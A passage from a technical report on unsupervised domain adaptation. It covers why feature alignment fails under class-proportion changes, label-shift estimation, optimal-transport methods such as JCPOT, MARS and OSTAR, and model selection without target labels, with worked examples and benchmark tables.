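Training with source labels leads to the top row. The better the classifier does on the source, the worse it does on the target.

If g(x) were 2 − x instead of x − 1 on the target, the features would still be uniform on [0, 1], and the labels would agree. Both maps reach zero source error and zero W₁, so they score equally on the training objective. Preferring smoother maps wouldn't help either, since we can draw both as continuous lines with no slope steeper than 1. The reversed sensor had the same ambiguity, but there optimal transport always produced the map with the lower transport cost. Here the result depends on the network's starting point and the details of training.

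The original inputs satisfy the covariate-shift assumption, because one rule labels both domains correctly. The features no longer satisfy it, because the network maps two inputs with different labels, such as −0.2 and 1.8, to the same feature.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, proved that such disagreement determines the target error once alignment has succeeded. Let D be the average disagreement between the source and target labelling rules, given the features, and let V be the total variation distance between the two sets of features. Then

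|Rₜ − D| ≤ Rₛ + V.

If training brings Rₛ and V to zero, the target error equals D. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, D is 1 with the first feature map and 0 with the second.

### When the class proportions differ

Class proportions are equal in that example, so a better feature map exists that aligns the domains perfectly. If the proportions differ, no such map exists. Zhao and colleagues prove this with the Jensen–Shannon distance d, a measure of difference between distributions that lies between 0 and 1. Let Y be the true labels, Ŷ the predicted ones and Z the features. By the triangle inequality,

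d(Yₛ, Yₜ) ≤ d(Yₛ, Ŷₛ) + d(Ŷₛ, Ŷₜ) + d(Ŷₜ, Yₜ).

The predictions depend only on the features, so they can't differ more between the domains than the features do, and the middle term is at most d(Zₛ, Zₜ). The other two terms compare true with predicted class proportions and are at most √Rₛ and √Rₜ. Since √Rₛ + √Rₜ is never more than √(2(Rₛ + Rₜ)), it follows that

Rₛ + Rₜ ≥ ½ (d(Yₛ, Yₜ) − d(Zₛ, Zₜ))²,

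as long as the class proportions differ more than the features do. Using separate feature networks for the two domains doesn't avoid the bound.

If the classes are split 50/50 in the source and 80/20 in the target, the squared distance between these proportions is about 0.073. With perfectly aligned features, the source and target errors must then add up to at least 0.037. This bound is only weak evidence that alignment will fail, since many users would accept a target error of 4%.

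A simpler argument gives a much stronger result. With perfectly aligned features, a classifier predicts class 1 equally often in both domains. If it is always right in the source, where half the examples are class 1, it also predicts class 1 for half of the target. Class 1 makes up 80% of the target, so at least 30% of the predictions there are wrong. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a classifier with no source error. The argument also covers imperfect classifiers, because in each domain the predicted share of class 1 can't differ from the true share by more than the error rate. The source and target error rates therefore add up to at least the difference between class 1's shares in the two domains.

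| Share of class 1 in the target (50% in the source) | Lower bound from the Jensen–Shannon distance | Lower bound from the difference in proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.037 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.156 | 0.50 |

Wu and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data with two overlapping clusters per class, one from each domain. The classes were split 50/50 in the source and 10/90 in the target, so a perfectly aligned network with no source error could classify at most 60% of the target correctly. DANN reached 59.1%, while a network trained only on the source reached 89.4%. Training with a Wasserstein critic gave an average of 50.8%, with a standard deviation of 32 points. When the target was also split 50/50, both alignment methods exceeded 99%. Replacing the domain classifier with a critic therefore gives no protection, because both methods train the features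 to have the same distribution in the two domains.

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four tasks using MNIST, USPS and SVHN, three digit datasets with different proportions of each digit. In each task, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. They attribute the decline to the different proportions. The timing is consistent with this, but their main experiment did not include a comparison with equal proportions, and a network that gradually swaps two similar digits could produce the same curve. In either case, someone without target labels would not see when target accuracy peaked and would probably train past that point.

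Johansson and colleagues changed the proportions by removing one digit at a time from the target. In one test both domains were plain MNIST, so the source contained everything in the target and no adaptation was necessary. DANN still did steadily worse as they removed more digits. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when few digits were missing, but ended up no better than training on the source alone as more were removed.

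They then kept DANN's features and retrained only the label classifier, using target labels. This recovered almost all the accuracy of a network fully trained on the target. The features still contained the information needed to recognize the digits, but the classifier trained on the source assigned wrong labels. The same is true of the example by Zhao and colleagues, where a classifier that predicts 1 below ½ would make no mistakes on the target. In such cases, a small number of target labels could recover much of the lost accuracy.

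### Covering the target instead of matching it

A classifier trained on the source needs the source features to include the kinds of features that occur in the target, but their frequencies don't have to match. Johansson and colleagues argue that the distance between distributions is therefore the wrong thing to penalize. Suppose the source is uniform on [0, 10] and the target on [0, 1]. The source covers the target completely, yet W₁ is 4.5. If the source is uniform on [0, 1] and the target on [1, 2], W₁ is only 1, although the source has no examples from the target's range. Johansson and colleagues show a similar reversal with MMD.

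They propose a different bound on the target error, with three terms:

- the source error, with importance weights wherever the source density is above a chosen minimum;
- a penalty for parts of the target where the source density is below that minimum;
- the extra target error that results from information lost in the features.

We can estimate the first two without target labels, but the third again depends on them. The third is zero if we can recover the original input from the features, but such features can't make the source cover more of the target than before. Johansson and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the network also learns to reconstruct its inputs, so that it discards less information.

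Wu and colleagues turned the same idea into a training method. They require only that

pₜ(z) / pₛ(z) ≤ 1 + β

for every feature vector z. Some features may then be up to 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source, and there is no limit on how much rarer they may be. If the classes are split 50/50 in the source and 80/20 in the target, class 1 is 1.6 times as common in the target, so β must be at least 0.6 for a perfect classifier to be possible.

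A relaxed Wasserstein distance expresses this as a transport problem. Every target point must send out all its mass, but each source point may receive up to 1 + β times its own share. Another version keeps the critic unchanged and filters the source batches instead. It ranks the source examples by how target-like the critic scores them and compares only the top 1/(1 + β) with the target batch. With β = 1, this drops half of each source batch.

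On the artificial data, all five relaxed versions exceeded 99% with β = 4. With β = 2, one of them averaged only 66%, although β = 0.8 would have been enough in theory. The results on digits were less clear. The table shows accuracy from MNIST to USPS, where the source always contained all ten digits.

| Digits in the target | Source only | DANN | Six relaxed versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 71.6% to 81.0% |
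| 5 to 9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 48.7% to 67.5% |
| 0 to 9 | 66.7% | 78.5% | 72.3% to 82.0% |

When digits are missing, every relaxed version beats DANN by 20 points or more. Some do better than no adaptation and some do worse. The version that ranked first on digits 0 to 4 ranked fourth on 5 to 9, where it beat no adaptation by about one point, so a user would need target labels to choose a version.

Relaxing the requirement also doesn't prevent swapped classes. Wu and colleagues prove that the classes align correctly if each connected cluster of target inputs has a single label and overlaps with the source, and the feature network is continuous and keeps a gap between the source classes. A continuous network keeps each connected cluster connected, so the whole cluster ends up on the same side of the gap as the part that overlaps with the source. For example, the domains could overlap if the source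 contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target contains medium-sized and large ones. The domains in the example by Zhao and colleagues don't overlap, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

In *Connecting Sufficient Conditions for Domain Adaptation*, Dhouib and Maghsudi (2022) show that several relaxed measures are closely related, and extend them to account for the source classes. They also give a theoretical reason for training the network to be confident about its target predictions, a common addition to these methods. They note that confidence alone can at best separate the target into the right groups, so the network has to learn from the source which class each group represents.

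### Poisoned source data

If two alignments score equally well on the training objective, a small change in the data can determine which one the network learns. Mehra and colleagues tested this by adding a small number of deliberately misleading examples to the source data, some with wrong labels. With 10% poisoned data, the target accuracy of popular alignment methods fell sharply, in some cases to almost 0%.

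An accuracy near zero is far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, which means that the network separated the target classes but gave them the wrong labels. When Mehra and colleagues plotted the features that DANN learned from MNIST and USPS, they found that the poisoned data had led it to align different digits with each other. Ordinary training on a single domain is much less sensitive to poisoned data because correct labels from the same distribution outnumber the wrong ones, whereas unsupervised adaptation has no correct target labels.

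### Pretrained models and speech

A pretrained model can serve as the feature network. Ganin and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and Shen and colleagues trained small networks on top of its features. The bounds still apply because they don't depend on where the features come from. Good pretrained features can lower J(g) by keeping the classes apart in both domains, but further training for alignment can raise it again.

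Speech researchers took up optimal transport later than those working on images and text. *Optimal transport meets speech* (Lu and Tsao, 2026) reviews uses of the method for recordings that differ in background noise, recording channel or language. The tasks include removing noise, recognizing speakers, languages and emotions, and detecting faked audio. Most of these tasks fit this section's setting, with labelled recordings from one set of conditions and unlabelled recordings from another.

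Lu and Tsao also describe methods that transfer knowledge from text models to speech models. In speech translation, for instance, adding a transport loss that brings speech and text features closer together improved translation significantly. If each recording comes with its own transcript, the risk of a wrong match is much smaller than in unsupervised adaptation, because transport only has to line up the parts within each pair.

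Emotion recognition has no such pairs when the target is unlabelled, and its class proportions can easily differ between source and target. Suppose half of a set of acted recordings are angry, but only 10% of the calls to a help line are. A network that aligns the features of the two sets perfectly and classifies every acted recording correctly will label half of the calls angry, and will be wrong about at least 40% of all calls. Avoiding these errors would require estimating the share of angry calls and giving the angry recordings less weight before aligning the features.

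## When class proportions change as well

Differences in class proportions between source and target cause trouble for optimal transport as well as for feature alignment. Suppose that class 0 lies at 0 and class 1 at 10 in both domains, but the classes are split 50/50 in the source and 80/20 in the target. A transport plan must deliver 80% of the mass to 0, but only 50% starts there, so it moves the other 30% from 10. As a result, 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of the mass at 0 carries the wrong label, even though neither class has moved.

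If each class is a single point, the correct label still has the majority there after transport. If the classes have some width, the wrong labels collect in one region. Let class 0 be uniform on [−1, 1] and class 1 uniform on [9, 11]. The optimal plan for squared distance keeps the points in order, so it squeezes class 0 into [−1, 0.25] and fills the stretch from 0.25 to 1 with points from class 1. A classifier trained on the moved points mislabels that stretch, which holds 30% of the target, while one trained on the original source would make no mistakes.

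Giving class 0 examples a weight of 1.6 and class 1 examples a weight of 0.4 would turn the source split into 80/20, and no examples would have to move. These weights are the ratios w(y) = Pₜ(y) / Pₛ(y), so we need to estimate the target's class proportions.

### Estimating the proportions under label shift

Under label shift, P(x|y) is the same in both domains, so a fixed classifier confuses the classes at the same rates in both. If ŷ is its prediction, then

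Pₜ(ŷ) = Σ_y Pₛ(ŷ, y) w(y).

We can measure the left-hand side on unlabelled target data. The numbers Pₛ(ŷ, y) form the classifier's confusion matrix, which we can measure on labelled source data that the classifier did not train on. With k classes, this gives k linear equations for the k unknown weights. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* proposes solving these equations, a method called black box shift estimation.

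The two clinics from the start of this report provide an example. At the first, 10% of patients have an infection, and 90% of the infected and 10% of the uninfected have a fever. At the second, half of all patients have a fever. If the classifier predicts an infection whenever there is a fever, the equations are

0.09 w₁ + 0.09 w₀ = 0.5 (predicted infected)

0.01 w₁ + 0.81 w₀ = 0.5 (predicted uninfected).

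The solution is w₁ = 5 and w₀ = 5/9, so 50% of the second clinic's patients have the infection. The weights can also correct individual predictions. Multiplying the odds of infection by w₁/w₀ = 9 raises a feverish patient's chance of infection from 50% to 90%.

With two classes, the solution reduces to

share of class 1 = (r − b) / (a − b),

where r is the share of the target that the classifier assigns to class 1, and a and b are the shares of the source's class 1 and class 0 that it assigns to class 1. The 2018 paper gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients, and the paper suspects that the real rate is higher. If we assume that it catches half of all cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of other patients, the formula gives 9.9%.

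The method needs three conditions.

- P(x|y) must be the same in both domains.
- Every class in the target must also occur in the source.
- The confusion matrix must be invertible. With two classes, this means that a and b differ.

Under these conditions the estimates converge to the true weights, even if the classifier is inaccurate or its probabilities are unreliable. A poor classifier does need more data, because the formula divides any error in r by a − b. At the clinics, where a − b = 0.8, an error of 1 percentage point in r changes the estimate by 1.25 points. If a were 55% and b were 45%, it would change it by 10 points. The paper's general bound on the squared error of the weights has the same structure:

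‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (C / σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m).

Here n and m are the numbers of source and target examples, C is a constant, and σ measures how far the confusion matrix is from being singular. The number of input variables does not appear, which is a large advantage over estimating density ratios or Wasserstein distances.

The other main approach, according to *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), is maximum likelihood with an algorithm called expectation maximization:

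1. Start with the source proportions.
2. Use the current proportions to recalculate each target patient's chance of infection.
3. Average these chances to get new proportions, and return to step 2.

Over successive rounds, the estimated share of infected patients at the second clinic rises from 10% to 26%, 40%, 46% and eventually 50%. The first round gives the 26% that covariate shift would imply because it still uses the old labelling rule. This approach requires the classifier's probabilities to be correct on the source data.

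Both approaches give an infected share of 50% whether the second clinic has an outbreak or only a thermometer that reads high. If it is the thermometer, the true share is still 10%. Only an impossible result shows that the assumption is wrong. For example, a fever rate of 95% would give an infected share of 106%.

### Estimating the proportions with transport

Redko, Flamary and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Transport for Multi-source Domain Adaptation under Target Shift*, estimate the proportions without a classifier. Their method, joint class proportion and optimal transport (JCPOT), looks for the proportions h that bring the reweighted source closest to the target:

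minimize W(Σ_y h_y Pₛ(x|y), Pₜ(x)) over all proportions h.

In the example with classes at 0 and 10, W₁ is 10 |h − 0.8|, where h is the share of class 0. This is smallest at the true share of 80%, where no mass has to move. Redko and colleagues prove that under label shift the true proportions are the only solution, provided that no class distribution is a mixture of the others. If class 2 looked like an even mixture of classes 0 and 1, adding more of class 2 would be indistinguishable from adding equal amounts of the other two.

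JCPOT can combine several sources, which all share the same h because there is only one target. It uses entropic regularization and repeats three steps:

1. Rescale each source's plan so that every target point receives its share.
2. Add up the mass that each class sends in each plan, and take a weighted geometric mean across the sources as the new h.
3. Rescale each plan so that every class sends its share under h, divided equally among its points.

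We can then use barycentric mapping or what Redko and colleagues call label propagation, which gives each target point the class that sends it the most mass.

The method was tested on 18 satellite images of Zurich, where the task is to identify roads, buildings, trees and grass. Each image in turn was the target and the other 17 were sources. Label shift is a plausible assumption because all the images come from one larger image taken in August 2002, and the class proportions vary widely between them. Average accuracy was 63% without adaptation.

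| | Barycentric mapping | Label propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transport | 50% | 59% |
| JCPOT | 60% | 73% |

Ordinary transport made the classifier worse, as in the worked example. Estimating the class proportions added 10 to 14 points, but with barycentric mapping the classifier still did worse than with no adaptation. Label propagation succeeded partly because it had many sources, since with only two it reached 66%.

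### When the classes move too

JCPOT and the confusion-matrix method both require P(x|y) to stay fixed. Under generalized target shift it changes along with P(y), and any target distribution could then result from many combinations of the two changes. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* restricts the possibilities to location-scale changes. Each feature of an input in class y may move and stretch,

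x → a_y x + b_y,

with different numbers for each class. The method chooses these numbers and the class weights together, so that kernel averages over the transformed source match those over the target. A new camera that changes brightness and contrast would fit this assumption, but one that blurs the image would not.

Under the restriction, classes can be identified by their shape. If class 0 is lopsided and class 1 is symmetric, moving and stretching cannot turn one into the other. But two Gaussian classes have the same shape, so either could have become either target cluster. The method's guarantee therefore also requires certain combinations of the source and target class distributions to be linearly independent. Kirchmeyer and colleagues also object that fitting a separate linear map for every class doesn't scale to many classes.

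In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues apply the restriction to only part of the information in the inputs. They extract components whose distribution within each class is the same in both domains after a location-scale change, and estimate the new class proportions at the same time.

### Aligning a reweighted source

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, put no restriction on how the inputs change. They assume instead that a network can learn features z = g(x) for which

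Pₛ(z|y) = Pₜ(z|y) for every class y.

Under generalized label shift, the source and target differ only in their class proportions once the inputs are mapped to suitable features. For example, handwritten digits from two collections might look different as images but have the same outlines. If the assumption holds, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the classifier's error rate on its worst source class. Unlike the bounds for ordinary alignment, this one contains no unknown joint error, but checking the assumption would require target labels.

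Their main method, IWDAN, adds class weights to DANN:

1. Train the features so that a domain classifier can't distinguish the weighted source from the target. Train the label classifier so that every source class counts equally.
2. After each pass through the data, estimate new weights from the confusion matrix and the target predictions, without allowing negative weights.
3. Average the new weights with the old ones and continue.

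Aligning the weighted source with the target produces generalized label shift if the weights are correct and each class occupies its own region of the feature space, which is the same in both domains. But the weights can settle on wrong values. Suppose the classes are split 50/50 in the source and 80/20 in the target, and the network has aligned the two domains with every weight equal to 1. If it makes no errors on the source, it assigns half of the target to each class. The confusion matrix then gives weights of 1 again, although at least 30% of the target predictions are wrong. The method has to correct its weights before the features become aligned in this way.

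It usually did well in experiments by Tachet des Combes and colleagues. To make the class proportions differ widely, they removed 70% of the source images from half of the classes in VisDA.

| Method | Original VisDA | VisDA with unequal proportions |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 48.4% | 49.0% |
| DANN | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| IWDAN | 63.5% | 60.2% |
| IWDAN with the true weights | 64.2% | 62.1% |

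The unequal class proportions removed most of DANN's gain over no adaptation, and IWDAN recovered most of what was lost. IWDAN also beat DANN on all 100 digit tasks with artificially varied proportions, by 6.6 points on average. In a separate test on digits, weighting only the alignment raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while weighting only the classification loss raised it to 84.5%. All these scores are the highest target accuracy reached during training, which probably favours DANN because its accuracy falls as training continues.

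### Finding the clusters first

The confusion matrix gives correct weights once the features of each class match across domains, but training needs those weights to make the features match. Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues (2021) criticize IWDAN's estimates for this reason in *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift*. Suppose both classes in the running example also move up by 6, so that 80% of the target is near 6 and 20% is near 16. A source classifier with its boundary at 5 then assigns everything to class 1, and the estimated split is 0/100.

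Their method, MARS, estimates the proportions without using the classifier's predictions:

1. Divide the target features into as many clusters as there are source classes. The size of each cluster gives its proportion.
2. Match each cluster to a source class so that the total distance between their means is as small as possible. Every cluster counts equally here, whatever its size.
3. Weight the source classes by the sizes of their clusters, and train a network with a Wasserstein critic to align the weighted source with the target. Repeat the estimate every ten training steps.

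In the example, matching class 0 with the cluster at 6 and class 1 with the cluster at 16 gives a total distance of 6 + 6 = 12. The opposite matching gives 16 + 4 = 20, so MARS finds the correct split of 80/20, even though the cluster at 6 is closer to class 1 than to class 0.

The matching is correct if, for every reordering σ of the classes,

Σ_y D(Pₛ(x|y), Pₜ(x|y)) ≤ Σ_y D(Pₛ(x|y), Pₜ(x|σ(y))),

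where D is the chosen distance between class distributions and there are no ties. This condition, called cyclical monotonicity, holds whenever each source class is closer to its own target class than to any other. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to check it, since it involves the target labels.

They also conclude that, under this condition, aligning the weighted features aligns each class. Their proof doesn't fully support this, because it assumes the distance between two collections of classes is zero, whereas the critic measures the distance between the pooled features. If the classes are equally common and 10% of each target class lies where the other class should be, the pooled features match perfectly even though the classes don't.

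Rakotomamonjy and colleagues compared methods on 34 image tasks with different class proportions. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each class, and chose the settings by reverse validation, without target labels.

| Method | Best or tied for best, out of 34 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 7 | 4.16 |
| DANN | 9 | 4.73 |
| Wasserstein critic, confusion-matrix weights | 9 | 4.95 |
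| MARS with Gaussian mixtures | 12 | 3.38 |
| MARS with hierarchical clustering | 21 | 2.95 |

MARS clearly ranks ahead of the other methods. In one three-class VisDA task, where class proportions changed from 40/20/40 to 20/60/20, MARS with hierarchical clustering reached 91.8%, compared with 81.5% without adaptation and 68.5% for DANN. But using no adaptation ranks above both DANN and the confusion-matrix weights, so correcting for proportions did not reliably help. MARS did worse than no adaptation on all three tasks from MNIST to MNIST-M. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues suggest that the change in the images in these tasks may violate their assumptions.

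### Mapping whole classes

Kirchmeyer and colleagues developed OSTAR, which keeps the feature network fixed after training it on the source. A second network φ moves the source features onto the target, while the class proportions p adjust to make this easier. The two solve

minimize Σ_y E[‖φ(z) − z‖² | class y] over φ and p,

subject to the moved source, with class proportions p, having the same distribution as the target features. A classifier then trains on the moved and weighted source. If only the proportions have changed, φ can leave every point in place, and the cost is zero. Because φ is a network, it can also move points outside the original sample.

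In practice, a Wasserstein critic enforces the constraint approximately, and p comes from the confusion matrix of the current classifier on the moved source. Kirchmeyer and colleagues prove that the problem has a unique solution, with the correct proportions and every class in the right place, under four assumptions:

- The source classes form separate clusters.
- The optimal φ moves each source class as a whole onto one target class.
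- Cyclical monotonicity holds for the distance W₂.
- The target class distributions are linearly independent, so none is a mixture of the others.

They describe these assumptions as mild, but the second is demanding because it concerns the solution as well as the data. Suppose class 0 is a narrow cluster around 0 and class 1 is a narrow cluster around 10, both move up by 6, and class 0 makes up 80% of the target. The correct map costs 6² + 6² = 72. A cheaper solution gives class 0 a share of zero, so its points don't have to move, and spreads class 1 over both target clusters. This costs 0.8 × 4² + 0.2 × 6² = 20 and labels the entire target as class 1. The other three assumptions hold here, so they aren't enough without the second.

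Kirchmeyer and colleagues also prove a bound on the target error with three terms: the classifier's error on the moved source, the remaining distance to the target features, and the effect of wrong proportions. The bound divides the distance by the smallest estimated class share, so a smallest share of 1% multiplies the distance by 100. Computing the last term requires target labels.

Their main test used VisDA with the same unequal proportions as in the IWDAN experiment. The table gives balanced accuracy.

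| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.5% |
| DANN | 47.6% |
| OSTAR | 49.1% |
| Wasserstein critic, confusion-matrix weights | 50.7% |
| MARS with hierarchical clustering | 51.9% |
| MARS with Gaussian mixtures | 55.0% |
| Wasserstein critic, true weights | 55.8% |
| OSTAR with information maximization | 58.8% |

The map alone beat DANN but did worse than the methods that retrain the features with class weights. Most of OSTAR's gain comes from information maximization, an added stage that also updates the feature network. It rewards confident predictions on individual target images and an even spread of predictions over the classes. On VisDA this even spread was close to the true class proportions, because only the source had unequal proportions. In the digit tests the target was unequal instead, and the full method still led, with 96.7% against 93.8% for the better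 version of MARS.

### Classes that occur in only one domain

If the target lacks some source classes, ordinary transport can give most of a region the wrong label. Suppose the source has three equally common classes at 0, 10 and 20, and the target has only the first two, each with half the mass. With squared distance as the cost, a third of all mass moves from 20 to 10, and a sixth moves from 10 to 0. Two thirds of the mass at 10 then comes from the absent class, so label propagation mislabels the half of the target at 10.

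Partial transport can leave the absent class unmatched. If it matches two thirds of the mass, the optimal plan keeps the classes at 0 and 10 in place and leaves the class at 20 unmatched. If it matches 90%, at least 23% of the total mass has to be matched from the absent class. The right fraction depends on how much of the source has no counterpart in the target, which we don't know in advance. Nguyen and colleagues used target labels to choose the fraction in their Office-Home test with missing categories.

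Under label shift, the confusion matrix or JCPOT can give a weight of zero to a source class that is absent from the target. Methods for generalized target shift have more difficulty. MARS fits as many clusters to the target as there are source classes, so it splits a real class in two. OSTAR's bound becomes useless because it divides by a class share close to zero.

A target class that the source lacks is a different problem, because no weighting of source examples can produce it. The best a model can do is mark those inputs as unknown. Ren, Guo and Yan (2026), in *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift*, treat both cases together. They call classes that occur in only one domain private and the others shared.

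Many earlier methods mark an input as private if its distance from the other domain exceeds a threshold. Ren and colleagues object that a shared class can move farther between domains than the distance between a private class and another shared class. For example, suppose class A moves from 0 to 6, class B stays at 20, and the target has a new class at 23. The new class is 3 from B, while A is 6 from its old position, so no single threshold can accept A and reject the new class.

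Their method, ReOT, makes the comparison locally instead. It assumes only that, near a shared class, private inputs are farther away than inputs of that class. A mask gives an infinite cost to matches between different classes, and relaxed constraints let points send or receive less than their full share. An input that exchanges little mass compared with others is probably private. In the example, inputs of the new class would compete with the target's B inputs, which are much closer to the source's B. Ren and colleagues report that ReOT generally outperforms existing methods on image benchmarks, for both missing and new classes. The target has no labels, so the mask relies on predicted ones. If A had moved to 16, a source classifier would assign it to B, and the mask would prevent the correct match.

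### When two clusters swap places

All methods that estimate proportions must tell which target cluster belongs to which class, and most of them use the cluster's position. To test this reliance on position, we again use a source with two equally common classes, each in a narrow cluster, with class 0 around 0 and class 1 around 10. The table shows each method's estimate of class 0's share of the target, assuming that the method solves its own problem exactly. In the bottom row, the classes have swapped positions in the target.

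| Target clusters | True share of class 0 | Confusion matrix | JCPOT | MARS | OSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 at 0 (80%), class 1 at 10 (20%) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Class 0 at 6 (80%), class 1 at 16 (20%) | 80% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Class 1 at 0 (80%), class 0 at 10 (20%) | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

After the swap, all four methods assign the same labels as before and so misclassify every target input. They still fit the unlabelled data perfectly, because the reweighted source has the same distribution as the target. The transport cost is therefore zero, and the confusion-matrix equations have a valid solution. The top and bottom rows contain the same unlabelled data, so no method could be right about both.

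Differences in shape could help detect a swap. If class 0 is wide and class 1 is narrow, a swap puts the wide cluster at 10. But the same data could come from two classes that stayed in place and changed their widths, so we would need to know which kind of change is possible.

The class proportions are also a clue if we know they have not changed. Suppose 80% of the source is class 0, while 20% of the target is at 0 and 80% is at 10. With fixed proportions, the large cluster at 10 must be class 0, so the classes have swapped. If we estimated the proportions instead, we would conclude that class 0 has become rarer. Allowing the proportions to vary fixes the failure at the start of this section, but it means we can no longer use this clue. If each cluster contains only one class, a single labelled target example would show whether the classes have swapped.

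## How the methods perform without target labels for tuning

Most adaptation methods have settings that someone must choose, such as the blur ε of a transport plan or the fraction s of mass that partial transport matches. In ordinary machine learning, we would try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out labelled data. A user without target labels can't do this. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) writes the remaining option as

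h* = arg max_h d(f_h, D),

where f_h is the model trained with settings h, D is a validation dataset and d is a score that needs no target labels.

Most researchers have used target labels for tuning. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 conference papers. Of the 35 with official code, 33 used target labels in that code to select models. Six of the papers described a label-free procedure, but the code for five of them used target labels. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) objects that this violates the main assumption of the field. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) still reports, for all competing methods on one benchmark, the best results selected using target labels.

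### Scores that need no target labels

Importance-weighted validation measures accuracy on labelled source data, counting each example in proportion to its importance weight. It relies on the same assumptions as importance weighting.

Courty and colleagues chose JDOT's settings by reverse validation, also called circular validation. A model is adapted from the source to the target, then back to the source using the predicted target labels. The score is the share of true source labels that the model recovers after both steps.

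Prediction entropy measures how uncertain a model's predictions are on the target inputs. If p_k is the predicted probability of class k, the entropy is −Σ p_k log p_k. With two classes, it is 0.69 for a 50/50 prediction and 0.33 for 90/10. The user keeps the settings with the lowest average entropy over the target inputs.

A variant of the earlier sensor example shows how these scores can conflict. Source inputs are uniform on [0, 2] and are labeled 1 if they are above 1 and 0 if below. Target inputs are uniform on [1, 3]. Without adaptation, the classifier keeps its boundary at 1. Transport adds 1 to every source input, which moves the boundary to 2.

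| | No adaptation | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted score | 100% | 0% |
| Circular score | 50% | 100% |
| True accuracy if the rule is fixed | 100% | 50% |
| True accuracy if the sensor adds 1 | 50% | 100% |
| True accuracy if the sensor reads 3 − x | 50% | 0% |

Importance weighting chooses the right model if the rule is fixed, and circular validation does if the sensor adds 1. Each score therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, as the methods do. In the bottom row, transport gets every target label wrong, but mapping back to the source reverses the mistake, so the circular score is still 100%. Prediction entropy can't distinguish the two models because both can be completely certain everywhere.

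Other scores also have weaknesses. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026, first released in 2019) introduced deep embedded validation, which computes importance weights from a network's features and then reduces the variance of the estimate. Musgrave and colleagues point out that the calculation divides by the variance of the weights, so nearly equal weights can produce enormous scores. Soft neighbourhood density is higher when target features lie close to many others, but a network that puts the whole target into one cluster also scores highly.

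### Twenty methods under realistic tuning

Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, tested 20 methods that work on fixed features. The benchmark, which they revised in 2025, has four simulated datasets and eight real ones with images, text, tables and brain signals. It uses nested cross-validation:

1. Hold out 20% of the source and target data for the final measurement.
2. Split the rest again, train with each combination of settings, and compute the scores without target labels.
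3. Retrain with the settings that a score prefers, and measure accuracy on the held-out target data.

They repeated both splits five times. Source accuracy determined which ordinary classifier each dataset used.

The choice of score still depended on target labels, because the main results use, for each method, the score that gave the highest average target accuracy on the real datasets. A user who has to choose the score without them may do somewhat worse.

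### Simulated shifts

The simulated data have two classes in two dimensions. In the simulated conditional shift, the inputs move together with their labels. The table shows accuracy with a support vector machine whose decision boundary can be curved.

| Method | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| KLIEP weights | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
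| Linear transport | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Entropic transport | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Entropic transport, tuned with target labels | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Training on target labels | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Under conditional shift, entropic transport does as well as training on the target, because the labels move with the inputs. Covariate shift violates the assumption that they do, and label shift violates the requirement that class proportions stay the same.

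Tuning with target labels fixes only the failure under covariate shift, where it raises accuracy from 0.71 to 0.89, still only one percentage point better than no adaptation. Under label shift, accuracy stays near 0.60 because no value of ε and no distance function changes how many labels of each class reach the target data. For exact transport, only the distance function varied, and choosing it with target labels raised accuracy under covariate shift from 0.72 to 0.87.

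Even a method suited to the shift needs a good way to tune it. A method designed for label shift, which reweights the classes to match kernel averages, reached 0.86 when tuned without target labels and 0.93 when tuned with them. The tuning without target labels used importance-weighted validation, which relies on an assumption that fails under label shift.

In the fourth simulated dataset, the target is a mirror image of the source across a diagonal. The source classifier gets 19% of the labels right, far fewer than random guessing would, and entropic transport gets 12%. One method that looks for a shared lower-dimensional space gets 86% when its settings are tuned with target labels, but only 20% without them.

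Reweighting hardly helped under covariate shift even though its assumption held. Lalou and colleagues suggest that the flexible classifier already fitted both domains well. With logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary, the results were different:

| Method | Accuracy under covariate shift |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.80 |
| Weights from two estimated densities | 0.88 |
| Weights from two fitted Gaussians | 0.89 |
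| KLIEP weights | 0.80 |
| Weights from a domain classifier | 0.55 |
| Training on target labels | 0.91 |

This agrees with the theory that weights matter when the model can't represent the true rule. The benefit also depends heavily on the method for estimating them. Weights from KLIEP didn't improve the results here, and weights from the domain classifier made them much worse.

### Real data

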